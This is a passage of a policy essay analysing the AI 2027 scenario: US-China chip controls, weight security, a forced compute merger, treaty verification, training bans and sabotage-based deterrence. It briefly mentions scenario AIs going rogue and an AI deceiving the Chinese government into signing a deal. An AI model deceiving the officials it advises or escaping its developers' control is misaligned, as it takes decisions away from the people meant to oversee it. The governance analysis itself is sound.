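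Ding also doubts that a new capability can change the military balance within weeks. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that adoption was slow. Electrification, for example, took decades to transform armed forces. He thinks China is worse at adopting new technology than Anthropic assumes, and notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He considers the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI a false one, partly because companies already mix the two countries' technology. The American company Perplexity, for instance, offers a Chinese model.

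One reader replied that Ding does not take seriously the possibility of massive improvement in a short time. Ding does discuss AI that helps build AI. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all their code and, for a while, spent every Friday cleaning up its output. He expects a whole economy to need far longer to adapt than those engineers did.

Ding's history is persuasive about economies and armies, but less so about AI research. In AI 2027, the company that builds Agent-4 is also the first to use it, so the AI can speed up progress without spreading anywhere else. If Ding is right that adoption takes a decade, losing first place for a few months does little harm, which weakens both the case for chip controls and the main objection to slowing down.

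Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He quotes Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams can sometimes lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. This finding concerns the number of competitors rather than the gap between the leading two, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic. His stronger point is that tighter chip controls make cooperation with China harder, especially if the two countries later want to use the chips to verify an agreement. Ding accepts that the controls might still be justified, but he wants their supporters to acknowledge this drawback.

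### Keeping the weights

Stealing a model can undo the effect of years of export controls in an afternoon, as the theft of Agent-2 does in AI 2027. A similar theft on the day of the vote would have erased OpenBrain's two-month lead. In the reruns, OpenBrain loses without that lead, even with the merger and the sabotage. An advantage in chips limits the damage, because China still needs chips to run and improve the stolen model, but it cannot quickly restore the lost lead.

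AI 2027 describes security with a five-level scale that the think tank RAND published in 2024. Each level is named after the attackers that a developer can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
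| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

In early 2026 OpenBrain is at security level 2 and working towards level 3, but defences against states are still far off. The scenario's security supplement rates the protection of algorithmic secrets separately from that of model weights. Secrets are harder to protect because an employee can remember an idea and take it to a new job.

Real companies publish too little for outsiders to place them on this scale with confidence. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its most capable models, including limits on how much data can leave its servers. It said these measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as a state that singles out the company. This protection corresponds roughly to level 3. In 2026 Graylin mentioned an accidental leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,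 and reports that unauthorised people had gained access to the company's Mythos model. Neither incident shows that anyone copied the weights, but they suggest that a company with stronger defences than OpenBrain's can still lose control of valuable technology.

Graylin concludes that nobody can secure software for long and that any lead based on it is temporary. This is probably too pessimistic about weights, which a company can keep in a few guarded places, but it is more convincing about ideas. The AI Futures Project also expects secrets to keep leaking through 2027 and 2028, because strict security slows research. If a company moved its researchers to a military base and took away their phones, many would quit. A developer that secured itself perfectly could therefore lose some of the lead it was trying to protect.

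To protect its models from theft by a state, a company has to reach security level 4 or 5 before it trains a model worth stealing, but OpenBrain tightens its security most after the theft.

### Merging American compute

OpenBrain's fivefold advantage comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the President make companies put defence orders ahead of other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and a government lawyer could argue that these include computing power. But the act does not clearly let the President close a company's research project, as he does in the story. Its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

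The government would also have to pay the companies fair compensation, which the Constitution requires when the state takes private property. In AI 2027, the companies accept token sums. OpenBrain gains 30% of the world's AI compute in the merger, a share that equalled roughly 6.6 million H100s at the end of 2025. Judging by the price of newer Nvidia chips, each H100's worth of computing power costs about $10,000, so the chips alone would cost about $66 billion. Nvidia was on course to double the world's stock of AI compute in 2026, so the bill in late 2027 would be much larger.

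An agreement between the companies would be easier to defend. The Defense Production Act lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and protects participants from antitrust claims. This fits the story fairly well, since the losing companies' leaders cooperate. But any of them could refuse, and every delay to the merger increases the lead OpenBrain needs.

Much of the compute does not belong to AI developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they rent much of it out. OpenBrain would need the equivalent of 70% of their compute to hold 50% of the world total. The five companies' other customers would lose the computing power their businesses run on.

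Moving the work would also take time. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and programs written for one kind often need extensive changes to run on another. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a single training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. OpenBrain's move should be easier, because American chips have better software and research includes many small experiments that can run separately. Even so, OpenBrain would be lucky to make good use of all its new compute within a month.

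The government's record on the remote-access rule suggests that it would be slow even to begin. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the loophole in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate did not vote on it, and BIS did not issue the rule until November. BIS (2026) stated that it acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. This was a popular measure against a foreign rival and it took ten months, so a measure that took property from the country's largest companies could easily take longer.

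A merger would end the race between American companies, so OpenBrain could slow down without an American rival passing it. But it would also remove competitors who might expose OpenBrain's mistakes or offer a trustworthy AI to check OpenBrain's own. In the story, distrust is the main thing that stops the small group in charge from seizing power. If the government planned a merger in advance, it could require outside evaluators, records open to Congress and an expiry date, safeguards it would probably leave out if it improvised during a crisis.

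### Whether a longer lead buys safety

All these measures rely on the assumption that a company further ahead will be more careful. Anthropic's promise to wait while it has a significant lead gives this some support. But chip controls don't slow OpenAI or Google, so even a two-year lead over China might not oblige Anthropic to wait.

American companies could also use a longer lead to keep racing, as OpenBrain does with its regained lead in April 2028. With a two-year lead, they could no longer use the excuse that China is close behind, but they would still want customers, and politicians might see the lead as a reason to press on until nobody could catch up. Supporters of a longer lead can reply that it at least makes a slowdown possible. Amodei's proposal to use an extra year or two is hard to carry out with the lead of 2026, but a 24-month lead would be long enough.

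Critics also fear that the controls push China to become independent. Graylin says that they have clearly sped up the development of Chinese chips, and that the gap between the two countries' models shrank to two or three months while the controls tightened. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia on paper as China's main source of AI compute in the year to early 2026, after the United States restricted another Nvidia chip. Anthropic replies that China began its largest chip programmes years before the controls, and that these programmes have not brought its production close to America's. Beijing's reluctance to let in Nvidia's H200 supports both positions. China now wants its own chips enough to turn down better ones, but that also means relaxing the controls may not persuade it to stop building its own.

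The disagreement is partly about when the decisive period will come. If it comes in 2027 or 2028, Huawei's memory shortage matters more than anything the company might achieve in 2032. If it comes in the mid-2030s, strict controls now could leave the United States facing a rival that no longer needs American chips.

Controls that start late do much less, because they stop new chips from arriving but leave China with those it already has. Suppose that Chinese compute would otherwise double every year, and that a perfect blockade stopped all growth on the day of the October vote. Six months later, DeepCent would have 29% less compute than otherwise. By the rule used in the reruns, it would have worked about 7% more slowly on average, which would add about a week to OpenBrain's lead. If the same blockade had begun two years before the vote, DeepCent would have a quarter of the compute it would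 otherwise have had and work at just over half the speed. OpenBrain, with the merger and the sabotage, could then finish first even if it started with no lead.

Rented chips are an exception, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer in a day. If Chinese companies still depended on such data centres in October 2027, the American government could slow them down just when OpenBrain needed it. Acting in November 2026 slows them sooner, but also gives them almost a year to find other chips before the vote.

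## Slowing both countries: agreements, verification and deterrence

If DeepCent slowed down too, OpenBrain could spend longer on safety than its lead allows. The size of the lead affects which terms each country would accept, but each would also have to believe the other was keeping the agreement. In 2026, some of the technology for checking this did not exist. The AI 2027 team still recommends such an agreement, even though it would let China catch up.

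### What each country would accept

The larger a country's lead, the longer it can slow down alone before its rival catches up, and a country with no lead falls behind at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. American companies have the same problem with each other. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they wanted neutral, government-backed guidance because no single company could credibly slow down alone.

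A simple bargaining model shows how the gap affects the terms. Let q be America's chance of winning if the race continues without a disaster, and r the chance that the race ends in a disaster for both countries. Winning is worth 1, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. An agreement removes the risk of disaster and gives America a share s of the benefits and China the rest. America gains from signing if s is more than q(1 − r), and China gains if 1 − s is more than (1 − q)(1 − r). Both gain if:

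q(1 − r) < s < q(1 − r) + r

| America's chance of winning (q) | American shares that both would accept if r = 30% | American shares that both would accept if r = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35–65% | 47.5–52.5% |
| 70% | 49–79% | 66.5–71.5% |
| 90% | 63–93% | 85.5–90.5% |

The range of splits that both countries would accept is always as wide as r, the risk of disaster. In this model, then, a deal is possible whatever the size of America's lead, as long as both countries see some danger. A larger lead only shifts the range in America's favour, but that makes an agreement harder to write because the simplest deal is an equal split. At a 30% risk of disaster, America would accept an equal split if its chance of winning were 50% or just under 70%, but not if it were 90%.

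Negotiations can also fail because the countries disagree about who is likely to win. Suppose America puts its own chance of winning at 70% and China puts its own at 50%. If both see a 30% risk of disaster, America wants at least 49% of the benefits and China at least 35%, so they can still agree. If both see only a 5% risk, they want at least 66.5% and 47.5%, which add up to more than 100%. Such disagreement is more likely in a close race, where each country can plausibly expect to win.

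### The negotiations in AI 2027

The scenario contains three attempts at a deal. In August 2027 China is two months behind and expects new chip restrictions to widen the gap, so it approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success. American officials have also wondered whether a treaty could commit both countries to halting research if someone found evidence of AIs going rogue. They think nuclear treaties could be a starting point, since large data centres are hard to hide. But they would rather increase America's lead, which is roughly what one would expect from a country that thinks its lead is growing.

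In December the two countries' AIs are equally capable, but the talks fail again. OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, so America expects to win the race and China expects to lose. These expectations matter more for bargaining than what the AIs can do that month, so the failure is little evidence against the idea that near-equals find it easier to agree.

American leaders might also see less danger in December than in October. With Agent-4 shut down, they could reasonably think that most of the remaining risk comes from DeepCent. The AI Futures Project's simpler explanation is that the main obstacle is political, since engineers in both countries think they could verify a deal.

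America is ahead when the two countries make their deal in July 2028, so an agreement does not require parity. By then, the AIs can offer both governments a convincing way to enforce a deal, using chips that run only a treaty-keeping AI, and public opinion has turned in favour of one. But the Chinese government signs on the advice of an AI that is deceiving it, so the story gives little reason to think that two well-informed governments would sign such a deal.

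### Four ways to check an agreement

AI 2027 describes four methods of verification, which governments could combine.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hackers and satellites look for large training runs | A country could train a model on a hidden, well-guarded server |
| Switching chips off | Inspectors confirm that the chips are not running | Both countries lose the use of most of their AI compute |
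| Monitoring built into hardware | A device sealed in a box with each chip reports what the chip is doing or blocks forbidden work | Someone might tamper with the device |
| AI lie detectors | Each country asks the other's officials whether they are cheating | Reliable detectors do not exist yet, and politicians do not want them |

Switching the chips off is the most reliable method, but each country would still assume the other had kept a few hidden clusters running. The AI Futures Project estimates that a cluster with 5% of the earlier compute could do research only about 5% as fast. In the race ending, OpenBrain takes about two and a half months to go from early October's version of Agent-4 to superintelligence, so at 5% of that speed it would take about four years.

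The reruns use a less reassuring rule, under which a developer with half the compute keeps three quarters of its speed because it can drop its least useful experiments first. If the same relationship held down to 5% of the compute, the hidden cluster would run at about 29% of the original speed and reach superintelligence in under nine months. Nobody knows whether the relationship holds over such a large cut. But a three-month pause looks fairly safe on either assumption, while a pause of several years might not be.

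Monitoring devices reduce this problem because they let the declared data centres keep working. A small secret project would then have to compete with large, monitored ones, even if those ran safer and less capable AIs at first. For this to work, each country would have to let the other help design the devices, supervise their installation and send inspectors to look for signs of tampering.

### What inspectors could do in 2026

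The verification hardware was not ready in 2026. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away. Scher and colleagues think remote checks are at an early stage and cheaters could probably get around them if nobody knew where the chips were. A chip's owner could, for instance, refuse to install the software update containing the monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore start by giving inspectors continuous physical access.

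*Article VII* of a related treaty draft lists verification methods that need little or no new hardware. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras and measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. The operator would also declare what its chips were calculating, and an international agency could repeat some of the work in its own facility. If the operator claimed to be answering customers' questions but was training a new model, the results should not match.

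An inspector who can repeat a company's calculations may also learn its secrets. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a standard argument against a verified slowdown is that countries would refuse checks that leaked trade secrets or other sensitive information. As its title suggests, the article is more optimistic and attributes the lack of a slowdown mostly to politicians. A country with a large lead has more secrets worth protecting, so this objection should be weaker when the lead is small.

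OpenBrain's committee could not have waited for new monitoring hardware. If governments had begun a two-year programme to develop it on the day of the October vote, they would have finished in October 2029, a year and a half after Safer-4. AI researchers might have developed it faster, but each government would then have had to trust devices designed by AIs, possibly including the other country's. A government that wants this option in a crisis has to pay for the technology beforehand.

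### A ban on training larger models

Scher and colleagues, all from MIRI's technical governance team, have drafted an agreement that would stop both countries well before they reach superintelligence. They presented it at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. America and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would limit how many calculations a developer could use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

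| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek trained R1 with about four times as much computation as the upper limit allows, so it could not train such a model again, though people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An unmonitored cluster of 16 could still break the rules, but if each chip managed 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

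The agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine any fixed limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now could produce a model that would take 243 times (3⁵) as much computation today. By the same estimate, a single breakthrough, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

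Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

An agreement between America and China alone would not last, since another country could catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from those that refused. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would also require members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop development in countries outside the treaty. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. In *What Would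 it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher also discusses destroying a violator's infrastructure.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", risks leaking sensitive information and costs the industry money. It also gives up useful AI capabilities and could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present race is worse in this respect. They consider these drawbacks worth accepting because many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%.

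America would still have its chips, so if the agreement collapsed, its companies could restart with far more compute than Chinese ones. This might reassure Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to fear that America would leave the agreement first. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which could add a decade or more to the time a country needed to build superintelligence after leaving. They decided against it, partly so that people could keep using current AI.

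The agreement would also have come too late for OpenBrain's committee. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before AIs can automate much of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. OpenBrain passes that point months before the vote. To stop Agent-4 from designing better algorithms, inspectors would have to monitor every large group of chips that could run it.

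### The AI 2027 team's Plan A

The AI 2027 team's recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would allow more AI development than Scher's agreement. The AI Futures Project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Under the plan, America and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AIs improve their successors faster and faster, as OpenBrain's do in *AI 2027*. According to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, people spend the next decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible.

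The two countries regulate AI jointly. Developers work at audited sites, which the plan calls "whitesites", and governments track 98.5% of AI chips. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, in Astral Codex Ten, explains that the deal is meant to be "trustless", meaning that neither country could break it even if it wanted to. If a project kept 1.5% of its former compute and its research slowed in proportion, it would need about 14 years to get from Agent-4's level to superintelligence, well beyond the planned delay. Under the rule used in the reruns, it would need only about 14 months. A country that gathered other people's untracked chips would get there even sooner.

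Critics called the tracking "Orwellian", which Alexander rejects. The objection is stronger against controls on research than against controls on chips, because restricting ideas could affect anyone, not just the few people who own data centres. Plan A handles ideas mainly through openness, by requiring developers to publish their findings. It also slows algorithmic research, so most progress comes from adding chips, which inspectors can count. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to an arms control deal that gives each country time to become confident in its systems without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

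Openness also lets followers catch up. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the team wants to prevent people from losing control of AI and a small group from gaining a temporary monopoly on superintelligence. Many companies and countries therefore get close to the frontier. America would be giving up the lead that the committee in AI 2027 was afraid of losing.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks this is why the plan would fail. The plan attracts China by offering it algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But if a deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment enforced by technology. The two countries would have to agree on terms before verification could show whether each was keeping them.

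Friedman's problem in the bargaining model is that a strong leader would accept only very unequal terms. This problem shrinks as the gap closes. By publishing its companies' methods, the American government would give up a lead of perhaps nine months if ChinaTalk's estimate of the internal gap is right, but almost nothing if China were two weeks behind. Plan A might therefore be easiest to accept when America's lead has nearly gone, but by then both countries could be too close to superintelligence to have time to install the monitoring.

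Others think the plan is too weak. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks and the companies' arguments that their systems are safe. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not protect the deal either, because if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the algorithm and could secretly run it.

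The team includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, and Kokotajlo accepts that it might be better. One person who worked on the scenario prefers either Plan S, with a delay of more than 25 years, or a version of Plan A that restricts the supply of chips instead of trying to stop algorithmic progress. He thinks this version could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. It would also shrink America's compute advantage, which could make the offer more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States.

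### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that cannot agree might still hold each other back with threats. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. The paper argues that if one country tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter countries from trying.

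Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this threat more stable. They say each government should explain in advance how it would escalate, so that a rival does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities and to be open enough about their projects that others do not attack out of fear.

AI 2027 includes elements of MAIM, but they do not stop the race. In August 2027 the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, and in December China considers war. The sabotage America actually carries out slows DeepCent by at most 40%, which would delay a two-and-a-half-month project by about seven weeks. An effective deterrent would have to threaten much more damage than this, probably through physical attacks.

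If the two countries were nearly even, such threats could be more credible, because neither would have AIs good enough to protect it from the other's attacks. A country that was far behind might lose the ability to retaliate, and could be tempted to strike while it still had a chance. But if both projects were weeks from superintelligence, each government would have to decide whether to attack without enough time for its spies to confirm what the other had built.

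Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a country to strike first, before its rival succeeds. That gives both countries a reason to act early. They must also recognise a dangerous project in time, without a signal as clear as a missile launch.

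MAIM would help OpenBrain's committee only if it stopped DeepCent as well. A Chinese threat could give the Americans another reason to slow down, but the committee would also need an American threat strong enough to keep DeepCent from using the pause to get ahead. Inspections would make both threats safer, because each government would be less likely to attack by mistake if it could see what the other was doing. Deterrence therefore depends on much of the same verification as a treaty.

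### Whether Beijing is racing

These proposals mostly assume that China's government wants superintelligence, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Congress in April 2026 that it does not. Chan (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in spreading AI through factories, hospitals, public services and scientific research. National programmes such as the AI Plus initiative support this, and the latest Five-Year Plan makes robotics a major priority.

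China's spending fits this description. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan does see an effort like the Manhattan Project in China, but it is an effort to make chips without foreign help. In AI 2027, by contrast, the Chinese government starts pooling its companies' AI research in mid-2026.

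Weaker evidence comes from how Chinese media treated AI 2027. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that readers in China could open the scenario's website without special software, even though the story ends with a coup against the Chinese government. An article on two large news sites omitted every reference to China from the timeline. The study suggests that consistent blocking of such forecasts could be a sign that Beijing had started treating advanced AI as a security priority. But most of the posts had very few readers in China, so the censors may not have cared about them.

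Chinese companies can race to build advanced AI even if their government does not. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building artificial general intelligence, and Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted better AI. Chinese models stay within months of American ones without a national project. If America slowed down alone, these companies could overtake it for ordinary commercial reasons, though probably later than a DeepCent with the state's full support would.

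China's priorities would make some agreements easier for it to accept. Scher's draft lets people keep using existing AI and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so a government that mainly wants to modernise its factories would give up less than one that wanted superintelligence. Chip tracking would be harder to accept, because foreign inspectors would be examining the industry that China is trying to protect from foreign pressure. American negotiators who fear that China wants superintelligence might also create that ambition if they persuaded Beijing that superintelligence would decide which country dominates the world.

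### The US–China talks

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that a few countries and companies could monopolise the technology. China therefore presents itself as a supporter of international rules, but it also wants the wider access to AI that American chip controls are meant to prevent.

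After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington said both countries had agreed to the term "super intelligence". China's statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, although Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November.

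The difference in names fits Chan's account. A dialogue about AI can cover trade, access to technology and economic uses, while one about superintelligence would focus on a danger that may not be Beijing's main concern. The difference could also reflect ordinary diplomatic caution.

An incident channel does not limit anyone's research, but it could have helped in AI 2027. OpenBrain gets its best evidence against Agent-4 soon after the October vote, and DeepCent knows about it by January. If American officials had immediately sent Beijing the evidence in a form that Chinese researchers could test on their own model, China would have had up to three more months to decide whether to stop. With a two-month lag, China would have had time to act before DeepCent had an AI as capable as Agent-4. If the companies had been level in October, DeepCent would already have had an AI that capable.
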